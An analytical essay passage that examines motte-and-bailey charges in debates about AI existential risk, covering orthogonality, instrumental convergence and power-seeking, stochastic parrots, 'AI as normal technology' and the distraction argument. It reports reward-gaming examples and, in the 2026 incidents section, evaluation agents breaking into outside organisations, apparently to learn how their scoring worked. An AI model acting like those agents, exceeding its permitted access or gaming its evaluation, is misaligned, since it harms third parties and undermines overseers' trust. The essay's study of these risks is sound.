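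*Superintelligence* mostly supports the defender. Bostrom writes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence. He adds that a machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would be "technically a lot easier" to build than one that values human welfare. He infers that the first superintelligence "may" have some goal of this kind unless people make a special effort. He needs the premise about ease to show more than a mere possibility, and he states that premise openly.

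Bostrom also had a reason to mention orthogonality, since many of his readers assumed that a superintelligence would be benevolent. However, the passage comes from a chapter whose title asks whether doom is the default outcome, and readers of such a chapter will probably take everything in it as evidence of how likely doom is. Even the defender thought that Bostrom should have warned readers against this, and that he was partly to blame if they misread him.

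As Cooper noticed, the premise that simple goals are easier to build is incompatible with the outer bailey. If the premise is true, the goals of intelligent machines are somewhat predictable, although not in a comforting way.

Belrose has a better objection to the premise. A programmer can specify how to calculate pi in a few lines but cannot do the same for human welfare, which would matter a great deal if people had to write an AI's goals by hand. Developers now train AI on huge amounts of human writing, and she argued that some goals are harder to instil than others because the relevant training data are harder to find. The defender did not believe Bostrom's premise either. Judging by this passage, Bostrom relied on a doubtful premise but did not retreat from one claim to another, so the motte-and-bailey charge fails.

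### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon suspected a different fault, that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstructed the argument from two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They were willing to accept both, but only if the word means something different in each.

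They argued that "intelligence" in the premise about losing control means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without ever questioning the goal. They compared the two to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

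A program that can think only about moves on a board is not dangerous, even if it plays better than any human. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that could think of these things could not also think that some things matter more than winning. If it could, they saw no reason to expect orthogonality to hold for it.

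Readers who discussed the paper online replied that a machine could have that thought without caring about it. One of them imagined a person who has excellent evidence that everyone around him is an unconscious simulation, and that the real human race will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. He would bribe, deceive and seize power to make white win, and his reasoning would be sound. A machine that cared only about Go would behave the same way without those beliefs.

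Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital that goals are stable leads to the same conclusion. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because by his present values the result would be terrible. A machine that wanted paperclips would likewise refuse to become benevolent, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky added that philosophers may define "intelligent" to exclude such a machine, but that this would not make it less powerful.

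Müller and Cannon had anticipated part of this reply. They allowed that a machine might know what is right and have no motive to do it, but they thought this extra premise needed its own defence. They are right that people sometimes change their goals after reflection, so nobody should assume that a machine's goals will stay fixed. But a machine that reconsidered its goals might end up with worse ones. The argument for risk requires only that reflection does not reliably lead to concern for humans, and the paper does not show that it does.

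Müller and Cannon's first premise is also stronger than many people who fear AI would accept. A reader objected that most of them think a superintelligence could escape human control, not that it would, and one of the two authors agreed that this might change the structure of the argument. Müller and Cannon also accepted that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

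They allege equivocation within a single argument. Like a motte-and-bailey charge, theirs concerns an apparently strong conclusion drawn from premises that are each acceptable on their own. But it is not a motte-and-bailey charge, because they do not claim that anyone retreats to a weaker claim when challenged and later returns to the stronger one.

### How strong instrumental convergence has to be

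Defenders of the doom claim usually rely on instrumental convergence to argue that danger is likely and not just possible. If agents with very different final goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off, a machine's particular goal matters less. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger version of this idea than its defenders have established.

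He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

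Bostrom argues that because certain instrumental values would help agents with many different goals achieve them (Goal Realization), many agents are likely to pursue those values (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world.

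One defence of the strong claim starts from misalignment, the difference between what an AI pursues and what people want it to pursue. Developers often have to train AI on a substitute for what they want. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

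Thorstad expects some misalignment, but points out that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned. The defence works only if AI would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goal. He doubts that developers will produce such an AI by accident, because language models understand moral considerations that the simple agents in these experiments did not. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was outdated by 2026, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation may behave differently when it has a task and the tools to carry it out.

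The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, positions that offer more options usually give an agent more power. They defined the power of a position *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the value of the best plan available from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*. The definition subtracts this reward because power should reflect only what the agent can still bring about. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

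In a simple hypothetical example of the argument, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places where it can stay. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in any order. A patient agent goes wherever the largest reward is, so it shuts down in only a quarter of the possible orderings. In this sense, the agent stays switched on under "most" goals.

Thorstad replies by imagining that the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland contains twelve ways of counting sheep, the largest reward lies there in 12 of every 15 cases. By the same reasoning, 80% of goals would lead the agent to enter Dreamland. Defenders of the theorem could answer that a sensible agent would see all twelve states as much the same, but then they could no longer predict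 an agent's behaviour by counting states, which is how they reached the conclusion about shutdown.

He also objects that reordering an agent's rewards reveals little about which goals it is likely to have. When he helps an old lady across the road, he could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. A crime ranks first in three-quarters of the possible orderings of these four outcomes, but nobody would conclude that he is likely to commit one. He argues that neither his upbringing nor an AI's training produces values at random.

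These objections leave a gap in the leading arguments, although Thorstad does not claim to have shown that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false. He may also be asking for too much, because the version of the argument he examines, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, includes the premise that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and one might be enough if it were sufficiently capable. But anyone who argues this way has to explain why that system would seek power, and cannot rely on what most agents would do.

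Goal Realization would be an easily defended motte for someone who wanted to predict an AI takeover. Thorstad does not accuse anyone of using it this way, and the charge would mostly not apply to the people he discusses. Carlsmith and Turner argue for the steps beyond Goal Realization. If their arguments are inadequate, they have failed to prove the bold claim without pretending to be making a different one.

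### "Could be dangerous" and "doom is likely"

Critics also apply the charge to the conclusion without examining how people reached it. In *AI Doomerism in 1879* (2025), David Gross reprinted a chapter by George Eliot whose narrator fears that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves and replace humanity. In the comments, a reader named Matthew argued that if a Victorian novelist could foresee the core of the case for doom, that case cannot really depend on the technical details of modern AI.

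When others answered that building minds much smarter than ours seems dangerous on its face, he called the case for doom a motte-and-bailey. He said the claim that AI could be dangerous needs little evidence and could be made equally well about aliens or large-scale human cloning, while the claim that doom is likely needs far more evidence. He defined belief in doom as the view that doom is more likely than not.

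One of Matthew's opponents replied that simple arguments could justify putting the chance of doom above 5% but not above 50%. He was very concerned, but he did not put the chance above 50% himself, so he had no bold claim to retreat from. Worrying about AI did not make him answerable for anyone else in the discussion who believed that doom was likely. The charge fails against him, although Matthew was right to insist on keeping the two views apart.

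Someone can also move honestly from the modest claim to the bold one without any new argument about how dangerous AI is. Another participant pointed out that the chance of doom differs from the chance of doom *if* human-level AI arrives soon. Suppose someone puts the second figure at 80% and ignores the danger from AI that arrives later. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives soon, her overall estimate of doom is 8%. If rapid progress raises that 10% to 75%, her estimate rises to 60%. These numbers are invented, but someone could come to believe in this way that doom is likely, just by watching AI improve.

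Matthew replied that early arrival does not by itself justify a high estimate, since anyone who expected such AI eventually should have counted its dangers all along. Early arrival would matter if the AI that arrives early is of a riskier kind. The woman in the example therefore needs to give her critics an argument for ignoring later AI, and saying "it could be dangerous" does not provide one. Whether she needs the 60% figure at all depends on her proposal, as the worked example in the previous section showed.

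### Extinction and disempowerment

The word "doom" can also refer to different outcomes. The essay *Levels of Doom* distinguishes between extinction, disempowerment (people survive but permanently lose control of their future), and a good future in which people keep that control. Existential risk covers both extinction and disempowerment. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of disempowerment can therefore truthfully speak of a 50% existential risk to an audience that takes this to mean a 50% chance that everyone will die.

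*Levels of Doom* describes a motte-and-bailey on each side of this ambiguity. A person whose real worry is extinction may argue about "existential risk", which is easier to defend because it includes disempowerment. A successionist, who welcomes the replacement of humanity by superintelligent machines, may believe that superintelligence is worth having for its own sake, even at some risk to humanity, but publicly make the more modest claim that it would bring abundance and stability.

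The essay describes types of people rather than quoting speakers, so it does not establish that anyone has retreated or returned. It is more useful as a guide to what a critic should ask. The broader claim may be enough to justify a treaty to prevent humans losing control of AI, if the treaty's supporters can show that disempowerment would be very bad. Some people doubt this because they already feel powerless and are reasonably content. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment and argues that many would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. A speaker who falls back from extinction to disempowerment therefore has to say which kind they mean and argue that it would be catastrophic.

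The opposite mistake is to think that refuting the claim of extinction refutes the whole case for AI doom. If machines cared about people just enough to keep some of them alive, many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still apply, and humanity would still have lost control.

### A bold claim in the title

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares left themselves no motte when they called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By "it" they mean artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. In the exchange under *AI Doomerism in 1879*, Matthew pointed out that the book's announcement contained no phrases such as "it's possible that". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building such a system because, they argue, building it would kill everyone.

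A critic can say that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, that they are far too confident, or that their arguments support a much lower probability of doom. A motte-and-bailey charge would need evidence that they give up their bold claim when someone challenges it, and they invited challenges by publishing their book. Other people could still create a motte on their behalf. An admirer who tells sceptics that Yudkowsky and Soares "really" mean only that AI carries serious risks is defending a claim that they did not make.

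The book's title is a conditional, so a reader can accept it and still think doom is unlikely because governments will act in time. That position is not a retreat from the title's claim. Someone who quotes the book as a forecast that everyone *will* die has left out the "if".

### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Neither developer had intended its systems to attack those targets, and the intrusions made it harder to dismiss "AI could be dangerous" as speculation.

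The incidents also provide some support for Goal Pursuit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the OpenAI agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. If so, they sought access to somebody else's computers as a means to an end, which makes the polite answers Thorstad obtained from GPT-4o less reassuring. The incidents do not show that the agents would have tried to disempower humanity, or that they were capable of it, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit remains unproven.

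The incidents are weaker evidence of doom if they would probably have happened anyway. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate of doom and thinks such breaches were twice as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that is not. Her estimate should rise to about 18%. If she thinks careless testing would have led to breaches in either world, her estimate should hardly change. An advocate who presents the incidents as proof that AI will kill everyone is arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey". Sceptics make a related mistake when they dismiss the incidents because nobody died, since the incidents can support the modest claim without proving the bold one.

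### Malaria nets and AI

Critics make a similar charge against effective altruism as a whole. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. They support cheap, well-tested measures, such as bed nets against malaria, as well as more speculative work on AI. The critics say that when anyone questions the AI work, effective altruists point to the bed nets, then return to AI once the questioning stops.

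Alexander replied in 2022, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, by describing effective altruism as a tower of assumptions. The lower floors include the ideas that people should help others and try to do it effectively. Claims about the far future and AI are higher up and depend on the floors below. Someone who rejects an upper floor can stay on a lower one, so Alexander argued that doubts about AI do not excuse refusing to give money for malaria nets.

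This is a good answer to someone who uses AI as a reason to ignore effective altruism altogether. It does not help someone who has been asked to justify spending on AI, because effective altruism's more basic claims do not establish that money should go to AI. The case for bed nets can even count against such spending, since, as Thorstad points out, doubts about speculative future threats make spending on problems such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

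The charge has a better case than most that the same party holds both positions, because effective altruists share a name and some principles. But they do not all share a view of AI, and a donor who gives only to malaria charities is not shielding anyone else from criticism by saying so. The charge is sound against a person or organisation that responds to a question about AI spending by praising malaria nets, then keeps asking for AI money without answering the question. Someone who asks people only to give more to effective charities can fully defend that request by pointing to the nets.

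## Charges against dismissals of AI risk

People who take AI risk seriously make the same complaint about those who dismiss it. They say sceptics assert something narrow and true, such as that language models learn by predicting text, and leave the audience believing something much broader, such as that language models will never be dangerous. Few of them call this a motte-and-bailey. They write about misinformation or smuggled conclusions instead, so the reader has to work out whether the complaint has the structure Shackel described.

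Four dismissals are open to it:

| Dismissal | Modest claim | Bold claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Stochastic parrots" | Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text | They cannot understand anything, so they cannot become dangerous |
| "Normal technology" | Society will take decades to absorb advanced AI | Governments need do little about loss of control |
| Distraction | Attention and money are limited | Existential risk is unreal or negligible |
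| Stupid goals | The orthogonality thesis does not predict what goals real systems will have | A very capable AI would not keep destructive or pointless goals |

### Parrots and predictors

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. The phrase "stochastic parrot" began as part of a warning about the harms of ever larger models. In *Stochastic Parrots* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist, recalled that Google turned the paper into an enormous news story by firing her co-authors, and that she had been watching the phrase on social media ever since.

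Other people now use the phrase to argue that AI is too simple to worry about. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper argued in *The Atlantic* that language models do not understand "anything at all", and explained that they write by guessing which word is likely to come next. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that his explanation was "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are seldom technically false but always mislead.

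Piper explained that developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. To show the result, she opened GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with only this training, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. Developers then train current chatbots to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, which is why a chatbot answers the question. Anthropic's Claude had installed GPT-2 for Piper in five minutes while also modifying a video game in another window.

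One of her readers objected that every language model remains a next-token predictor throughout training, because later training only shifts the probabilities. The reader was right about the modest claim that a chatbot still writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token and picking one.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued against inferring the bold claim from the modest one. According to a theory that he thinks neuroscientists increasingly accept, the human brain also learns by predicting what the senses will report next, yet nobody concludes that a person doing arithmetic is only predicting sensations. He also described research at Anthropic on how Claude decides where to end a line of text, which is itself a next-token task. Claude tracks its position using spirals in a six-dimensional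 space and rotates them to compare numbers. Training a system to predict text evidently does not limit it to crude methods of prediction.

The analogy with the brain defeats the argument that a model cannot understand because its makers trained it to predict, but it cannot establish how much the model does understand. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly argues that there is some truth in calling models "just autocomplete", but that the comparison also implies that they only memorise, which is false or at least not obvious.

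Piper came close to making a motte-and-bailey charge when she asked why people whose real argument is that AI lacks consciousness keep "retreating to mumbling about token prediction". But she did not show Harper giving up his bold claim under challenge and later returning to it. He made the bold claim and the easily defended one in the same article and offered the second as a reason for the first, which is the fallacy "Motte, therefore Bailey".

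The claim that AI systems do not understand anything is weak support for the conclusion that they are not dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so whether or not they understood what they were doing. An argument meant to reassure the public has to show that AI systems lack the abilities needed to cause harm.

### Seven claims under one label

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) separates seven claims that people make with Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot". They may mean that a language model is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state; that its competence is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar problems; that it lacks the internal process that real reasoning requires; that it cannot revise its beliefs; that it has no goals; that nobody can hold it to account for what it says; or that it lacks consciousness or a soul.

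Evidence can count against the claim about brittleness but hardly against the claim about souls, and the claim about accountability depends partly on what role society chooses to give the machines. The essay therefore accuses critics of language models of forming a "conflationary alliance", the researcher Andrew Critch's term for a coalition whose members use the same word to mean different things. A critic who loses the argument about brittleness can switch to accountability without admitting it, although the essay concedes that this may not be deliberate.

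That is a motte-and-bailey charge, though it doesn't use the term, and it has the usual difficulty with groups, whose members may hold different views. Bender and Margaret Mitchell declared a shared doctrine by signing the 2021 paper, but their views have since diverged. Bender co-wrote a book in 2025 that calls the models souped-up autocomplete and rejects words such as "understanding" for them. Mitchell and her colleagues argued that year against building fully autonomous agents, for reasons that assume the agents can do far more than parrot. Bender has not retreated from the bold claim, since she still makes it in public, and Mitchell can hardly be providing cover for a claim that her own later work contradicts.

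The essay is also too quick to reject the first of the seven claims. If the "current state" means all the text that a model can take into account at once, then any model with a limit on that text is a Markov chain, however sophisticated its calculations. That doesn't help a sceptic, who would need the claim to mean that a model only looks up how often one word follows another, which is false.

### When "AI cannot" stops being true

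It is risky to base a dismissal on claims that AI cannot do something, because new systems keep proving such claims wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve without training. When the foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

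A sceptic who said in April 2026 that AI cannot find its way around a new environment had good evidence, but very little by October. She could revise her view honestly by saying she had been wrong, becoming less confident in her other denials, and naming the ability she now thinks is missing. She would be retreating if she said she had only ever meant that AI does not *really* understand, then told her next audience that it cannot cope with anything new.

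Proposing a harder test after a system passes the old one can be honest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare benchmarks to false summits. Researchers solve one, discover that it measured less than they had hoped, and move on to the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but this revealed little about whether it could practise law. This defence is much more convincing from someone who explained the limits of a test before a machine passed it.

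The opposite error is to treat each solved benchmark as proof of broader claims about AI. Another of Piper's readers complained that people had begun to act as though refuting the parrot thesis proved that superintelligence would arrive within ten years. The ARC Prize Foundation itself did not claim that Astra's score amounted to general intelligence.

### What "normal technology" means

Narayanan and Kapoor define "normal technology" in their opening lines to include electricity and the internet, and deny that the phrase understates AI's impact. Many people will still take it to mean that there is little to worry about.

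Their case for slow change distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the time people and institutions take to adopt those products. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign the factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious. The software company Epic sold a sepsis-detection tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but later missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

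*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that people can decide how much power to give AI, however capable it becomes, and can use audits, monitoring and limits on access to keep it in check. A robot that stole paperclips from a shop because its owner wanted them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone trusted it to run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help to settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth until further measurements resolved the question. They want governments to fund research on AI risks, build early warning systems, require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. The essay does not make the bold claim a critic might expect next, that governments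 can ignore loss of control.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licences for building powerful models and bans on releasing models that anyone can download, because they think concentrating AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They do not dismiss the risk, since they concede that some measures they favour, such as open releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they ask governments to be ready to change course. They also openly state and argue for their bold conclusions, such as the claim that drastic intervention would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

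The label "normal technology" is easier to criticise than the essay. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe a future where chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. The writer worried about having misunderstood him, but thought "normal" was the wrong word for that future. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor called the essay the most influential thing either of them had done, and renamed their newsletter to reflect their new focus. Many people will have seen the slogan without the definition, and some will have heard a more comforting claim than Narayanan and Kapoor made. That is a reason to choose a better slogan, but it does not show that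 they switch between the two meanings.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's most detailed exchange has been with the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes six theses of *AI as Normal Technology* and calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". A commenter on *AI is Not Normal Technology* credited the reply to Scott Alexander. Members of the two teams have also debated each other in pairs.

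The forecasters answer that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often with little involvement from their institutions. Another found that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since many people can use AI without using it much.

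A more important question is who has to adopt AI before it becomes dangerous. AI Futures Project names the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. The companies can use their own models for research whether or not hospitals adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so readers can't use it to conclude that AI in weapons is nothing to worry about.

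Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment and much less in development. The intrusion at Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because the agents were taking part in a developer's own test. A defender could reply that giving agents access to live computer systems is already a kind of deployment. But if every use counts as deployment, hardly anyone would dispute the claim, and it would no longer support leaving development unregulated. A defender who made that reply and then resumed arguing against rules on development would deserve a motte-and-bailey charge. Nothing in the essay commits Narayanan and Kapoor to arguing this way.

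Narayanan and Kapoor have also made predictions that could be proved wrong, which people who retreat to a motte avoid. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results are some evidence against the second prediction but don't settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people often give to charity voluntarily, and they would not be inventing an excuse, because they had already made that point in 2025.

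### Distraction

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms start from the plausible premise that attention is limited. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from sources that include a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, remarks by Timnit Gebru and a blog post by David Thorstad. Their version has two premises:

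1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while advocating self-regulation, allows companies to frame discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

Someone could accept the whole argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms and still think that AI might kill everyone, because the argument isn't about whether the risk is real.

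Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they thought the release of ChatGPT explained this more simply than warnings about extinction did. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Joe Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also disputed the second premise, arguing that attention to one danger can draw attention to others, though they conceded that some trade-offs were possible. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might put money into cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

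Some of this evidence is thin. Continued interest in AI ethics, inferred partly from Google searches, does not show how much more there would have been without the talk of extinction. Policy also changes quickly, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in the month the paper came out. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, though that is no reason to reject the arguments.

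In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its benefits or present harms. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People were already more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

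This is good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or misinformation, but it doesn't measure effects on funding or legislation. Survey respondents can be very concerned about everything at once, while a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to two projects, and a parliament has limited time for debate. To find out whether warnings of extinction have displaced other work in these areas, researchers would have to track budgets, hearings and bills over several years and compare them with a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

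Even good evidence that existential risk draws attention away from other problems would not show that people should talk about it less. Attention to a serious danger is not a distraction just because it leaves less for other things, any more than a fire distracts a household from its broken boiler. The critic also needs to show that existential risk deserves less attention than it gets. Someone who says "I take no view on extinction, I only say that it distracts" has left out that premise.

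The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the prospect of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that it takes the focus away from more important things. She made both claims together and did not retreat from one to the other, so this was not a motte-and-bailey. Swoboda and colleagues do not accuse anyone of one either. They say that they were reconstructing a line of thought and were not attributing all of it to any particular person, so their paper does not show that Mitchell, Gebru or anyone else used a motte-and-bailey.

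### Human failings and the off switch

The same paper comes closer to Shackel's pattern when it examines the argument that the dangers of AI come from human failings, such as recklessness and malice. On this argument, society can deal with the danger by correcting those failings and has little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues offer a counterexample in which researchers working separately each do something sensible, but the combined results are dangerous. A defender could answer that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But in that sense every harm from any technology comes from human failings, so the claim becomes trivially true and no longer gives anyone a reason to ignore superintelligence. This defender is hypothetical, however, so this is a warning about how the argument could go.

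Other sceptics say that people will have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence, and they describe the call for a six-month pause as an attempt to do so. But they doubt that the chances would last once a machine could out-plan and manipulate the people who could turn it off. Schmidt had openly changed his mind by 2023, when he warned that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

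### Goals too stupid to keep

Some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, argue that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not spend its intelligence on paperclips. A writer called lumpenspace argued in a post that predictions of doom depend on real systems becoming extremely capable while keeping "completely stupid goals". In a 2026 online discussion of the post, a critic of the accelerationist view used Shackel's term "motte-and-bailey" to describe it.

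Another participant began a defense of the post with the modest claim that people often cite the orthogonality thesis against the suggestion that an AI would develop complex, interesting goals, even though the thesis doesn't establish what goals real systems will have. The critic agreed with much of this but suspected the defenders of holding the much bolder view that it doesn't matter whether a superintelligence shares human values, or that one without them would be good. The critic wanted to argue against the bolder view even if the defenders retreated to the modest claim, which the critic called "your Motte".

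The critic made this accusation in advance, admitting to having no example from the person being addressed. The critic did have one from lumpenspace, who had written that a universe organised around growing intelligence would create new value, while one full of paperclips would be worthless. When asked about it, the defender did not retreat, but said openly that intelligence is good, whether or not it is human, and explained why.

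The defender drew on the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that a mind becomes intelligent only if something in it is driven to think. Land infers that a fixed goal imposed from outside cannot control a highly intelligent mind, and points out that human brains did not stay bound to the ends they evolved to serve. The obvious objection is that a machine with the goal of making paperclips would have an excellent reason to become more intelligent first. It could spend most of the universe's history improving itself and start making paperclips near the end. The defender treated this as an edge case of doubtful plausibility and offered a weaker version of Land's view, in which the part of a mind that scores outcomes might stay simple while more intelligent parts developed their own drives and found ways around the scoring. The defender openly presented this claim as weaker, which makes it a revision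 of the original position.

The weaker version gives people who fear AI no reason to worry less. They too cite evolution's failure, as a sign that designers may be unable to permanently set what an AI wants, and an AI that outgrew the goal of making paperclips could also outgrow kindness. The defender thought that holding an AI to human values would mean slowing the growth of intelligence. The critic disagreed that the two conflict, since many human goals, such as lasting friendship, call for minds that keep growing. Neither could have settled this disagreement by showing that the other had used a motte-and-bailey argument.

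## How conflict theory and mistake theory explain a disagreement

Two people can each defend one clear claim about AI, never retreat from it, and still disagree. A mistake theorist looks for the fact or reasoning step that one of them got wrong. A conflict theorist asks what each of them stands to gain or lose, and whose welfare each cares about.

### Alexander's contrasts

Scott Alexander's 2018 post on Slate Star Codex mostly contrasts how mistake theorists and conflict theorists see the same issues. Mistake theorists value debate because everyone brings some expertise to it, and together they can find the best policy. Conflict theorists think debate settles little. In their view, an employee can discuss a pay rise with the boss, but both know they are on opposite sides, and the result depends mainly on how much power each has. If the boss keeps appealing to principle, he is probably offering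 a bad deal.

In a dispute over interest rates, a mistake theorist sees two similar groups, each with some experts and some trolls, who all want a healthy economy, and thinks the only interesting question is which group is right. A conflict theorist starts from the inequality between a small, rich elite and a much larger number of poor people, and so thinks the elite gains by confusing the people, while the people gain by staying united.

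Mistake theorists want smarter experts, politicians and voters. They distrust passion because people can be just as passionate when they are wrong. Alexander illustrates this with protesters who block a hospital entrance until the doctors agree to diagnose lupus. Conflict theorists want more organisers and protesters, and they distrust cleverness. They think anyone can see that farm labourers deserve more than $9 an hour when the chief executive makes $9 million, and that clever people use their skill to argue against the raise, for example with slides claiming it would set off the Yellowstone supervolcano.

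Mistake theorists also think free speech is vital, while conflict theorists regard enemy arguments much as a soldier regards leaflets from enemy planes urging surrender. To illustrate the mistake theorists' view, Alexander asks readers to imagine that a drug company owns their hospital, fires doctors who prescribe rival products and suppresses studies of side effects. Any sensible patient would leave. But a critic whom Alexander quoted in his follow-up on Slate Star Codex pointed out that the hospital is a better example for conflict theory. A patient who learns that the owner controls what the doctors say has discovered a conflict of interest, and has good reason to stop treating their advice as honest error. Alexander agreed that this seemed right.

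Each theory also explains why people hold the other. Mistake theorists think conflict theorists have made a mistake, perhaps by forgetting to be charitable, while conflict theorists think mistake theorists are on the enemy's side, or at best neutral in a way that helps whoever is already powerful.

### Easy and hard versions

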